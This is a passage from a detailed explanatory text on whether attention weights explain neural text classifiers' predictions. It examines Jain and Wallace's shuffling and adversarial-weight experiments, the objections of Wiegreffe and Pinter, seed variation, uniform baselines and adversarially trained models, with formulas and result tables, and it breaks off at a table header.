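2. If that is true, attending to very different words should have changed the prediction.
3. For many texts, very different weights leave the prediction unchanged.
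4. Those weights are as plausible an explanation as the original ones.
5. Two heatmaps that hold different words responsible can't both be right.

If all this is correct, nothing favours the original heatmap over its rivals, and it doesn't explain the prediction.

The experiments support the claim that very different weights often give the same prediction. As with shuffling, this means we cannot conclude that the model made a prediction *because* it attended to the input in a specific way, as Jain and Wallace put it in their discussion. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) still takes their result to show that one observed attention pattern need not be necessary. The title *Attention is not Explanation* makes a stronger claim, which the rest of the argument has to support.

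The expectation that different weights should change the prediction comes from a counterfactual view of explanation. On this view, as Naim and Asher (2024) state it in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, a feature explains an output if the input has the feature and the output would have been different without it. The well-known difficulty is overdetermination, where several causes are each enough for the effect. If a review calls a film brilliant, moving and superb, and each word alone is enough for the prediction, then no single word passes the test, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them explains anything. Naim and Asher accept that overdetermination may be harmless in text classification, although they think a set of very different weightings still leaves people wanting to know what the weightings have in common.

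Jain and Wallace caution that a prediction may have several sufficient explanations, and this applies to the search too. They consider an incomplete explanation acceptable in some settings but a problem in others. It could well be a problem in medicine, where a doctor who sees one symptom highlighted may not realise that the model would have made the same prediction from three others.

Their argument that the two heatmaps cannot both be right is weaker. They write that "both waste and was cannot simultaneously be responsible" for the prediction. But if most of the weight can move to "was" while the prediction stays at 0.01, the hidden state there must have a strongly negative token score. Since "was" is not a negative word, that score most likely comes through the recurrent encoder from the rest of the review, possibly including "waste" itself. Both heatmaps might then reflect the same evidence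 at different positions. That would make the word label on the second heatmap misleading, but it would give little reason to think that the original and adversarial weights are incompatible explanations.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* traces the argument to a general assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If so, one text with one prediction should have one explanation, and a method that allows two must be unfaithful. The assumption is too strong, since a model could reach the same output through different reasoning. The paper also warns that disproving faithfulness by counterexample is too easy. Every explanation simplifies the model, so one can always find inputs where the explanation and the model disagree, and it would be more useful to measure how faithful an explanation is.

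Jain and Wallace suggest using the maximum JSD of a text to measure how reliable its attention weights are as an explanation. By that measure, the heatmaps for positive diabetes cases are reliable and many of those for film reviews are unreliable, which seems right, but Text C's weights would also count as unreliable, which seems unfair.

Another objection is that the experiment could never have settled a causal question. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that causal explanation requires a surgical intervention, one that changes only the attention weights, and that deep neural networks don't allow this. The objection has less force against Jain and Wallace's classifier than against a network with many layers. The classifier's attention comes near the end, so they could replace the weights without changing any hidden state. But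 doing so broke the link between the weights and the hidden states, from which the model normally computes them.

That link matters most for the claim that the adversarial weights are equally plausible. Jain and Wallace judge how well a set of weights accounts for a prediction by how close its output is to the original, so the adversarial weights do as well as the model's own to within ε. This standard doesn't take into account how the model computes its weights. Given the hidden states of the "waste" review, the trained scoring network produces only one attention distribution, which highlights "waste". Tutek and Šnajder describe the alternatives as putting much of their weight on words irrelevant to the task, which the scoring network may well have learned to avoid. Jain and Wallace concede that the adversarial weights may be unlikely under the attention mechanism's parameters, but they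 treat this as a limitation and keep their conclusion. Wiegreffe and Pinter base their reply on this limitation, objecting that no trained model had produced those weights.

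## The reply: why weights that no model produced may not count

Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their objections as a blog post. Jain answered with another post, and he and Wallace revised their paper to address some of the objections. In their published reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter make four objections to the permutation and search experiments.

### The objections

One objection is that an attention distribution is not a "primitive", meaning a part of the model that anyone can set independently of the rest. A scoring network computes the weights from the hidden states, and training adjusted that network together with the encoder and the output layer, so the parts depend on each other. People had a reason to read the weights as an explanation because the model had learned to put weight on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that Jain and Wallace removed "the very linkage which motivates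 the original claim" when they replaced the weights with numbers from elsewhere.

This reply defeats the claim that the adversarial weights are an equally plausible explanation. In the "waste of time" review, the trained model never computed an average with most of the weight on "was". An explanation of why something happened has to cite something that did happen, so the adversarial heatmap doesn't explain the base model's prediction. But the original heatmap may not explain it either, because it could accurately record weights that made no difference.

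Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that a second explanation doesn't refute the first, because people offer attention weights as *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. This objection gets weaker as the number of alternatives grows. Highlighting one of three redundant words is informative, but highlighting one position is much less informative if almost any other would do. The objection therefore works better against the adversarial search, which only has to find one alternative, than against the shuffling results.

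The objection about freedom concerns the separate search on each text. With 177 free dimensions in an average film review, the search over the 4,356 IMDb test reviews could adjust about 771,000 numbers, each to suit a single review. Wiegreffe and Pinter say it is no surprise that Jain and Wallace found what they were looking for. That is fair, but a predictable result can still be important. The freedom comes from the base model's last step, and many people who published heatmaps had apparently overlooked it. This freedom becomes a problem if someone treats the search as evidence about what a model could learn to do.

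Finally, Jain and Wallace gave no baseline for how much attention weights normally vary between training runs. Training starts from random numbers, so the same network trained twice can end up with different attention weights. If retraining alone typically moved the weights by a JSD of 0.3, an adversarial distribution at 0.3 would not be unusual. But variation that large would also make it harder to trust any one run's heatmap. Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), in *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint talk looking back on the dispute, accept that high variation between runs can count against attention as a faithful explanation.

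### What model consistency requires

Wiegreffe and Pinter want an adversary to be a trained model whose own attention mechanism produces the divergent weights. Let φ stand for all the learned numbers in a classifier, including its encoder, scoring network and output layer. A successful per-instance search establishes that

for every text x, there is a distribution α that is far from the base model's weights and keeps the base model's prediction when applied to its hidden states.

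A model-consistent adversary has to meet a different condition:

there is one φ such that, for every text x, the weights αᵩ(x) are far from the base model's weights and the prediction ŷᵩ(x) is close to the base model's.

In the per-instance version, the weights for one review place no constraint on the weights for the next. In the model-consistent version, a single set of parameters has to work for all of them. (In practice Wiegreffe and Pinter measure both distances as averages over a test set, so individual texts can fall short.)

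The softmax shows why this is harder. The ratio of two weights in the same text is

αᵢ/αⱼ = exp(eᵢ − eⱼ),

and each e depends only on the hidden state at its own position. A scoring network must therefore give the same ratio whenever the same two hidden states occur together, whatever the rest of the text contains.

Suppose two invented three-word texts have token scores (3, 5, 1) and (2, 5, 1), and the last two hidden states are the same in both. The base model puts almost all its weight on the first word, so its weighted averages are about 3 and 2, and its predictions are 0.953 and 0.881. A per-instance adversary can move all the weight off the first word in both texts. It can split the weight equally between the scores of 5 and 1 in the first text, which gives 3, and 1 to 3 in the second, which gives 2. No single scoring network can do both, because it must split the weight between those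 two words in the same ratio in each text. If it uses the equal split, the second prediction rises from 0.881 to 0.953, far outside the limit of 0.01.

Real hidden states depend on context and rarely repeat exactly, so the constraint is looser than in this example. An adversarial model can also learn a new encoder and output layer, which changes the hidden states and the token scores. Finding out how much model consistency limits an adversary therefore requires training one.

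An experiment halfway between the two would freeze the base model's encoder and output layer and retrain only the scoring network, rewarding it for producing different attention weights without changing the predictions. Neither paper reports such an experiment. It would test the objection about primitives most directly, because it would show whether an attention mechanism could produce the same predictions from the same hidden states while giving more weight to other words.

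### Dependence and retraining

Two questions are confused in this dispute. The first, dependence, is whether a particular model's output depends on its attention weights when its hidden states are held fixed. The second, retraining, is whether another model of the same kind could be trained to make the same predictions while attending to different words.

Jain and Wallace described their counterfactual experiments as measuring "the degree to which a particular (attention) heat map uniquely induces an output", or how much the output depends on that particular heat map. Wiegreffe and Pinter's demands for an adversarial model and for a baseline both concern retraining.

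| Experiment | What stays the same | What changes | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the weights | parameters, hidden states | which position gets which weight | dependence |
| Searching for adversarial weights on each text | parameters, hidden states | the whole attention distribution | dependence |
| Erasing the largest weight | parameters, hidden states | one weight, with the others rescaled | dependence |
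| Training from other random seeds | architecture, training data | all learned parameters | retraining |
| Training with equal weights | encoder design, training data | all learned parameters, with no learned attention | retraining |
| Training an adversarial model | architecture, training texts | all learned parameters, with a reward for different weights | retraining |

Knowing whether a prediction depends on the attention weights doesn't tell us whether retraining would produce the same weights. In text B, with token scores (4, 0, 0, 0) and weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the prediction depends heavily on the weights. But a retrained encoder could move the decisive evidence to the second position, giving scores of (0, 4, 0, 0), and a retrained scoring network could put the 0.7 there, so the prediction would still be 0.943. In text A, all four scores are close to 3, so the prediction hardly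 depends on the weights. But every training run might still put the largest weight on the same word, because that word predicts the label best across the training data.

A heatmap that accompanies a prediction is supposed to explain what one model did with one text, so whether the prediction depends on the weights matters more directly here. Substituting adversarial weights tests that dependence even though no trained model produced them, just as flipping a switch tests whether a lamp depends on it even if no one in the house would have flipped it.

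Evidence from retraining counts against the base model's heatmap only under a further assumption, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* calls the "model assumption": two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, two models with the same predictions and different heatmaps would prove that heatmaps don't reflect reasoning. But this assumption is as doubtful as the one about similar inputs, since an adversary trained to attend elsewhere may well compute its answer differently. Each heatmap could then be faithful to its own model. In this respect, a model-consistent adversary is weaker evidence about the base model than a per-instance one, even though it is harder to find.

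Retraining matters more to people who want to learn about the subject matter. A doctor might look at heatmaps to learn which symptoms go with a diagnosis, and would be misled if another equally accurate model highlighted different ones. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues call this explanatory multiplicity in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They point out that models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory explanations of the same input, and that any action based on an explanation inherits this instability, even if the explanation is faithful to its model.

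### What Jain and Wallace can still maintain

In their talk, Jain and Wiegreffe summarise Jain's reply to the original blog post. He agreed that the primitive is the attention mechanism, not the heatmap, but asked why people then show heatmaps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether we can tell from attention which one the model used.

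At the last layer, the weights the model actually used partly explain its output. The classifier adds up the products αₜsₜ, and in text A the first position supplies 2.10 of the total of 2.98. With different weights, the other positions could have supplied nearly the same total, but they didn't. Philosophers call such cases preemption. If two people throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, the first throw is the cause, even though the second stone would have broken the window anyway. Adversarial weights are like the second stone, in that they show the output could have come about another way but not what produced it. This defence works for positions in the text but not for words, because the encoder may have copied the evidence at the first position from the fourth.

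Jain and Wallace can therefore still claim that, for many texts, the prediction did not depend on which position got most of the weight, and that a word shaded dark in an attention heatmap may not be the source of the evidence. But they cannot claim that the adversarial weights explain the prediction equally well, or that ordinary training might just as easily have produced them.

Jain and Wallace also keep their demand for exclusivity, the requirement that an explanation should not have very different rivals. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject this demand if an explanation only has to be plausible, because several explanations can be plausible and people would have to judge them. But Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that exclusivity is "well-defined" under a strict notion of transparency, where the goal is to understand the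 model as a whole. They write that if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, analysing attention doesn't tell us how the model's inputs lead to its outputs. Under that notion they dispute only how to run the test, and the defence that attention is *an* explanation works only for people who want less than full transparency.

Some of the disagreement came from an unstated assumption. According to Jain and Wiegreffe's summary, Jain acknowledged that he and Wallace had assumed that every explanation must be faithful and had not made this clear enough.

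### Was the intervention surgical?

*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) evaluates the experiments using the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. On this theory, one variable causally explains another if intervening on the first would change the second. The intervention must be "surgical", meaning that it isolates the relationship in question from other causes. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, testing the direct effect requires holding B constant.

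Grimsley and colleagues accept that changing attention weights to see whether the output changes is the right kind of experiment for this theory. They also argue that adversarial weights aren't wrong just because they produce a counterintuitive heatmap, since it may reveal a real causal relationship. But they deny that the experiments were surgical. Attention depends on a long series of earlier calculations, so they argue that the relevant system includes those earlier layers as well as attention, and that the experimenters held only part of it constant. They think Wiegreffe and Pinter imply the same point in objecting to the separation of attention from the rest of the model.

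Grimsley and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from this than Jain and Wallace did. They argue that if researchers cannot intervene on attention surgically, they cannot establish that it causes the output, and so "by definition, attention is not explanation". They recommend looking for non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones, or ones that show why the differences between two systems are irrelevant to what they have in common.

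The entanglement they describe is real. In the recurrent classifier, the hidden states determine the attention weights and also enter the weighted average. They are a common cause of the weights and the prediction, so a correlation between the two would show little about whether the prediction depends on the weights. The usual remedy is to hold the common cause constant and set the weights by hand, as Jain and Wallace did. It is hard to see how an intervention could test that dependence more precisely.

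The complaint about separation doesn't support the case either. On Woodward's theory, an intervention is supposed to override whatever normally determines the variable, so cutting the link between the hidden states and the attention weights is part of what makes it surgical. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the experiment cut attention off from its causes. Grimsley and colleagues make what is in effect the opposite objection, that it didn't isolate attention enough.

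Grimsley and colleagues also argue from complexity. In a network with many connected variables, one may affect another only through a chain of intermediate ones, and holding that chain constant would block the effect. But Woodward's theory requires an experimenter to hold constant only the variables that could influence the outcome by another route, not those that transmit the effect. If those had to stay constant too, nobody could show that a switch turns on a lamp, because the switch works by changing the current in the wire. Neural networks are also unusually easy to experiment on, since a researcher can read and set every number inside them.

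They add that changing the weights doesn't produce smooth changes in the output, especially in classification. The predicted label does jump from one class to the other, but Jain and Wallace measured the probability, which is a smooth function of the weights.

There are two real limits on what such interventions can establish. Attention weights must sum to 1, so no one can change a single weight and leave the others alone. Moving an amount δ of weight from position j to position t changes the weighted average by

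δ(sₜ − sⱼ),

which depends on where the weight came from. There is no single number that is the effect of the weight on "waste". One can only compare whole distributions.

The more serious limit, already noted for shuffling, is that an experiment that keeps the hidden states constant can't measure what a word contributed through the encoder. Grimsley and colleagues are right that the variables people care about lie outside the attention layer, so manipulating attention alone can't show that a word caused a prediction. Attention may still causally explain some outputs, however. For discharge summaries with a diabetes code, moving the weights changed the output a great deal, which is good evidence that the weights were a cause of the output in those cases.

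### Weights outside the model's training

A newer version of the objection is that an intervention is informative only if it puts the model into a state that its training prepared it for. Madsen and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. The first, agreement, requires an explanation's importance scores to predict, within a set tolerance, the effect of intervening on the model. The second, validity, requires the interventions to belong to a "training-supported intervention family", which means that training must have exposed the model to such altered states or explicitly prepared it for them.

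Their own language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word to see how much it mattered gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. They argue that the usual methods for removing a word from an ordinary model's input, such as replacing it with zeros or a random word, measure how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs.

Shuffled and adversarial attention weights would fail the validity condition because, in training, the base model's output layer received only averages that used the scoring network's weights. But this does little to support relying on heatmaps. The trained scoring network produces exactly one distribution for a given text, so there is no valid alternative to compare it with unless the text changes. The claim that the weights explain the prediction would then have no valid test to support it. Training a classifier with randomly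 altered attention weights some of the time would expose its output layer to such weights, but the result would be a different classifier from the one whose heatmaps are in question.

How much an unfamiliar state matters depends on what the model does with it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push a network's internal vectors outside their normal range. They call this shift harmless if later layers ignore it. They call it "pernicious" if it causes changes in behaviour that the experiment misses, or if it activates hidden pathways, so that the network reaches its output through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. They stress that the harm depends on what the experimenter wants to claim.

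In Jain and Wallace's classifier, only a dot product and a sigmoid follow the weighted average. A change in the average therefore affects the prediction only if it changes the dot product with the output vector θ, which is how the average normally affects the prediction. No later layer exists that could contain a hidden pathway. The worry about hidden pathways is much more serious for a transformer, where many layers may follow the altered attention.

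Validity still has some force against the token scores. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the training signal that reaches the score at position t is

αₜ(ŷ − y),

where y is the correct label, 0 or 1. A position with a weight of 0.7 gets 700 times as much signal as one with a weight of 0.001. Training on that text therefore does almost nothing to correct the score at a position the model ignores, and an adversarial distribution may put all its weight on such positions. Some of those scores could be accidents. But accidental scores would tend to vary, and shuffling would then change the predictions. For the many texts where the median change was close to zero, it is more likely that the ignored positions carry much the same evidence as the others.

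Looking unnatural does not make an intervention misleading, either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the normal prompts, so Liu and Chen could tell which of their 1.4 million interventions depended on them. They then tested whether the distance between an altered vector and the model's normal vectors could identify the interventions that had produced the expected answer only through a planted pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest normal vector scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so the misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to normal.

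This is a problem for tools that rely on distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score responses in AI training, flags an altered vector if its Mahalanobis distance from normal is more than two. It then labels a flagged vector pernicious if the vector changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference under study. Liu and Chen found that Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results across models and tasks. The rule would also classify Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights as harmless because they barely change the output, but that unchanged output is the finding in dispute.

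In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen found that successful interventions rarely depended on abnormal activity in individual units, with a rate of at most 0.8% in the GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on such activity when an optimiser produced the intervention and had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. Optimisation was also risky in the models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when a pathway was visible in the activity of individual units, one type of learned intervention worked mainly through that pathway in 81% to 100% of its successes.

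Jain and Wallace's adversarial search is also an optimiser. Their classifier has no hidden pathways for the search to exploit, but the search can still pick out ignored positions that happen to have convenient scores. A random shuffle doesn't select positions by their scores, so the shuffling results are less open to this objection.

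## The first controls: uniform attention and different random seeds

Before training an adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter ran two simpler controls. They trained the classifier with equal attention weights to see which tasks benefit from learned ones, and they retrained the ordinary classifier with different random seeds to see how much its attention weights vary from seed to seed.

### A classifier with equal weights

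The uniform baseline keeps the bidirectional LSTM and the output layer but fixes every attention weight at 1/T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. The prediction is σ(s̄), where s̄ is the unweighted average of the token scores. The weights are equal during both training and testing, so the encoder and output layer can adapt to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the models by F1 score on the positive class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model labels positive).

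| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | F1, learned attention | F1, uniform attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 19 | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Jain and Wallace wrote that attention modules "consistently yield improved performance", but on three of these six tasks the improvement is under 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter decided that AG News and 20 Newsgroups were not useful test cases and dropped them from their later experiments. They kept SST, which they called borderline.

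That line is hard to justify from the scores alone. Attention adds 0.009 on SST and 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups, which is about three of the latter's 334 test posts. Retraining from a different random seed can change a score by more than that. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), Madhyastha and Rishabh Jain (not Sarthak Jain of the original paper) trained similar LSTM classifiers from ten random seeds each. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points on SST and 1.3 on IMDb.

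The gaps are largest for the longest texts, and the arithmetic suggests why. A uniform model can imitate one with learned attention if its token scores are

s′ₜ = T αₜ sₜ,

because the plain average of these is Σₜ αₜsₜ. For text B, which had weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and token scores (4, 0, 0, 0), the new scores would be (11.2, 0, 0, 0), and the prediction would still be 0.943. In a discharge summary of 1,858 tokens, a single decisive word would need a score of about 5,200 to have the same effect. The encoder has to spread the evidence over many positions instead, and this is presumably harder in a long document. Still, the uniform model's 0.706 on Diabetes shows that it manages a good deal of this.

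### Does attention have to be necessary?

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two datasets on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They concluded that shuffled or adversarial weights on tasks that don't need attention are not evidence against attention as explanation.

On those tasks, though, the principle leads to the same conclusion as Jain and Wallace's. If attention doesn't explain predictions on AG News, then a heatmap of an AG News article is misleading. Leaving the dataset out makes sense when asking whether attention can ever explain a prediction, but it doesn't help anyone who already has a heatmap from a task like that.

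Another problem with the principle is that a trained classifier may depend on its attention weights even if a different classifier, trained without them, would do equally well.

Vashishth and colleagues trained some models with equal attention weights from the start, and imposed equal weights at test time on models that had learned their own. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, except for translation, where it shows the drop in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations.

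| Task | Loss when trained with equal weights | Loss when given equal weights only at test time |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| SST | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| IMDb | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Yelp | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| SNLI (inference) | 41.8 | 42.9 |
| CNN (question answering) | 30.8 | 55.9 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 10.4 | 29.4 |

On IMDb, a model trained without learned attention does almost as well as one trained with it, with an error rate of 10.1% against 9.3%. But removing the learned weights from a model trained with them raises its error rate to 15.6%. A uniform baseline would miss this because it measures whether the task requires learned attention, not whether the trained model uses it. On AG News and SST, both changes reduce accuracy only slightly, so the case against the heatmaps doesn't have to depend on the baseline there.

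*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar contrast in experiments on zebra finches, where briefly silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanently damaging it caused only a temporary deficit. The paper warns that a sudden intervention also disturbs whatever lies downstream of its target. This applies to the 6.3-point loss on IMDb too. Training had fitted the model's token scores to a weighted average, so part of the loss may come from scores at positions the model had learned to ignore. The loss shows that the model depends on its attention weights, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much attention contributes.

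Applied consistently, the necessity principle would also rule out too much. Jain and Wallace note that convolutional and averaging encoders do about as well as the LSTM on their classification tasks. The LSTM therefore isn't needed either, so the principle would imply that nothing inside it could explain its predictions. That can't be right, because the LSTM made those predictions.

Showing that a model needs learned attention is not enough to show that attention explains its output. Translation models perform much worse without learned attention, but *The elephant in the interpretability room* cites work by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods, which score each input word by its effect on the output, matched source words to their translations better than attention did.

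There is a better argument for the principle, which is that training may have little reason to shape weights that hardly affect the predictions. In the binary classifier, the training signal that reaches the attention score eₜ is

(ŷ − y) αₜ (sₜ − S),

where y is the correct label and S the weighted average of the token scores. The signal vanishes when every position scores the same. At the first word of text A, whose token scores are (3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9), the factor αₜ(sₜ − S) is 0.014. At the first word of text B it is 0.84, or 60 times as large. If most texts in a task were like text A, the final weights could owe a lot to the random numbers that training started from. Retraining from other starts is a way to find out.

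### Eight random starts

For the seed control, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with the same design and data but different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's initial parameters. They compared these models' attention distributions with the base model's on each test text, then plotted the largest JSD for each text against the base model's largest attention weight, separately for each class. Jain and Wallace had used the same kind of plot for their adversarial weights, so the two can be compared.

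On SST, attention hardly changed from seed to seed. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the distributions "surprisingly robust" and give this as a reason for keeping the dataset. The result is also evidence against a strong form of their own principle, which would imply that unnecessary attention weights are arbitrary. Learned attention adds almost nothing to the F1 score on SST, yet training produces similar weights each time.

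By contrast, the weights on discharge summaries without a diabetes code varied widely between seeds, even though attention helps more on Diabetes than on any other task. A likely explanation is that no particular word marks the absence of diabetes, so these summaries provide only a weak training signal. The scoring network would then learn mainly from the positive cases, and its weights on the negative ones would be a by-product.

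Text length probably exaggerates the contrast between the datasets, because attention can vary far more over 1,858 tokens than over 19. Length can't fully explain the contrast, though, since Wiegreffe and Pinter single out the negative class within Diabetes.

These results change what a large adversarial JSD means. On SST, the per-instance search found weights much further from the base model's than retraining did, so ordinary training would be unlikely to produce them. On the negative Diabetes cases, both the search and retraining produced weights very far from the base model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that this makes the adversarial results there "seem less impressive".

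Two changes in attention can have the same JSD but move the weight to different words. Retraining with a new seed might move attention from "insulin" to "glucose", while the adversarial search might move it from "insulin" to a comma. The seed control gives a scale for the size of a change, but it doesn't test whether the new weights are sensible.

### Variation as evidence against the heatmap

Someone who distrusts heatmaps can read the same Diabetes result as evidence against them. If ordinary retraining changes the attention weights as much as a deliberate search does, retraining is enough to show that one heatmap is unreliable. Wiegreffe and Pinter came close to this view in their talk on the paper, where they wrote on a slide that if trained models can vary in attention while giving similar predictions, the weights "might be bad for explanation". Training with different seeds is the simplest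 way to get such models.

Madhyastha and Jain take this reading. They hold that if a model does well on a task, the factors behind a decision should be roughly the same whatever the seed. Using Jain and Wallace's code and most of their datasets, they found that on average 40% to 60% of the most important words or other units differed between seeds. Attention varied most on Diabetes, and SST was at the low end. This agrees with what Wiegreffe and Pinter saw, though they interpret the variation differently.

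But Madhyastha and Jain found the same instability in two kinds of explanation that aren't read off attention weights. One used gradients, and the other used LIME, a method that alters a text many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. A gradient describes how a particular network responds to its input, so if gradients differ between seeds, the networks themselves probably work differently. Their heatmaps should then differ too, and a method that gave every network the same explanation would be wrong about some of them.

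Equally accurate models can differ in this way. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, varying the seeds and some settings. The training data fitted two rules: accept a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, or accept it only if they are also properly nested. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind, but they disagreed about strings like ")(", which have equal numbers but no proper nesting. Differences in attention on the ordinary strings predicted which rule a model would follow on the unfamiliar ones.

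This doesn't show that the patterns caused the behaviour. Li and colleagues disabled the attention heads whose patterns tracked nesting and found that some had been counteracting the nesting rule. An attention pattern can be a good sign of how a model works without being the mechanism, so this study is only a partial defence of variable heatmaps.

Stability across seeds depends on the encoder as well as the dataset. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, repeated the seed comparison with a plain recurrent network, which lacks the LSTM's gates, and found unstable attention on SST, where the earlier experiment had found agreement between seeds. They regard instability as an obstacle to faithful explanation and propose replacement weights designed to be more stable.

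Their definition of stability requires that small changes to the attention weights leave the prediction almost the same. Ideally, no change to the weights, however large, would alter the prediction. Jain and Wallace counted that same property against attention, which shows how far apart the standards in this debate are.

Stability by itself is a poor test of faithfulness. The uniform baseline has the same attention weights for every seed, so its JSD is zero, but its heatmap doesn't help explain the model's predictions. Madhyastha and Jain made attention more consistent by averaging each network's parameters during training, which reduced the divergence between seeds by about 60% in one set of experiments. This may help people who use heatmaps to learn about the task, but it doesn't show that the more consistent weights better explain any one model's predictions.

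One could decide between the two readings by imposing the attention weights from one seed's model on another's hidden states. If the prediction changed, each model would depend on weights that suit its own hidden states, and both heatmaps could be faithful. If the prediction stayed the same, the difference between the heatmaps would not matter to the output. The second result is more likely for the negative Diabetes cases, because shuffling their weights had little effect and the search easily found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. In those cases the variation between seeds does count against the heatmap, since retraining does not reliably put the attention on the same words and the prediction does not require it to be there.

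## Training an adversarial model end to end

Retraining with new random seeds shows how much attention varies without a deliberate attempt to change it. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained adversarial models to reproduce the base model's predictions while attending to different positions. Each model used one set of parameters for all texts, as they had demanded of Jain and Wallace's adversaries.

### The loss

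The procedure starts from a finished base model, whose predictions and attention weights stay fixed. The adversary has the same architecture, and training can change all of its parameters, including the encoder and the output layer. For each training text the loss is

L = TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ · KL(α′‖α),

where ŷ and α are the base model's prediction and attention weights, and ŷ′ and α′ are the adversary's. Training lowers the loss by keeping the predictions close and driving the attention distributions apart.

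The Wiegreffe and Pinter code computes the adversary's loss from the base model's saved attention weights and predictions, not from the true labels. It calls these saved outputs "gold" targets, though the term normally means the correct answers. If the base model classifies a hostile review as positive, the loss rewards the adversary for doing the same. The adversary's F1 score is measured against the true labels, but training improves it only indirectly, by making the adversary imitate the base model's predictions.

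λ sets how large a change in the prediction can be offset by a given divergence in attention. Suppose the adversary moves all its attention to a word that had a weight of 0.001 in the base model. The KL divergence is then ln(1/0.001) = 6.9. With λ = 0.001, the KL term lowers the loss by 0.0069, so the move reduces the total loss only if the prediction changes by less than 0.69 percentage points. With λ = 0.01, the limit is 6.9 points.

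KL has no upper limit. Moving all the attention to a word that had a weight of one in a thousand gives a KL of 6.9, and a weight of one in a million gives 13.8, so λ has to be small or the attention term would outweigh the prediction term. JSD hardly distinguishes the two moves (0.689 and 0.693). Wiegreffe and Pinter trained with KL but reported JSD, which makes their results comparable with the per-instance search. Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, used JSD in the loss as well. They divided both terms by their maximum values, which made λ unnecessary.

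### The sweep over λ

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries with between 10 and 16 values of λ on each of four datasets. Each adversary is one point on a graph, with its average JSD from the base model on the horizontal axis and its average TVD on the vertical axis. The curve through the points shows how much the predictions change as the attention moves further from the base model's.

Wiegreffe and Pinter treat a convex curve as evidence for the claim that attention is not explanation, because the curve stays flat at first and rises late, which means attention can change a lot before the predictions change much. They treat a concave curve as evidence against the claim, because it rises steeply from the start, so even a modest shift in attention changes the predictions noticeably.

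Here are six of the settings for two of the datasets:

| λ | IMDb F1 | IMDb TVD | IMDb JSD | Diabetes F1 | Diabetes TVD | Diabetes JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| 0.0001 | 0.907 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.781 | 0.016 | 0.385 |
| 0.0005 | 0.905 | 0.016 | 0.141 | 0.759 | 0.029 | 0.494 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 | 0.645 | 0.067 | 0.693 |
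| 0.01 | 0.885 | 0.039 | 0.691 | 0.643 | 0.069 | 0.693 |

The first row, with λ = 0, is a control. The second model gets no reward for attending elsewhere, but its predictions still differ slightly from the base model's because imitation is never perfect on new texts. In the other rows, only the increase over this difference is due to moving the attention.

On IMDb, F1 drops only slightly over most of the range of divergence. At λ = 0.001, the JSD is 0.615, not far from the maximum of 0.693, and F1 is still 0.905. Even an adversary whose attention hardly overlaps with the base model's scores 0.885, slightly above the 0.879 that Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifier with equal weights achieved. On Diabetes, λ = 0.001 lowers F1 to 0.690, below the 0.706 for equal weights, so steering a model away from the base model's words can hurt more there than giving it no learned attention.

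For each dataset Wiegreffe and Pinter singled out the adversary with the highest F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4:

| Dataset | λ | F1, base model | F1, adversary | TVD | TVD at λ = 0 | JSD |
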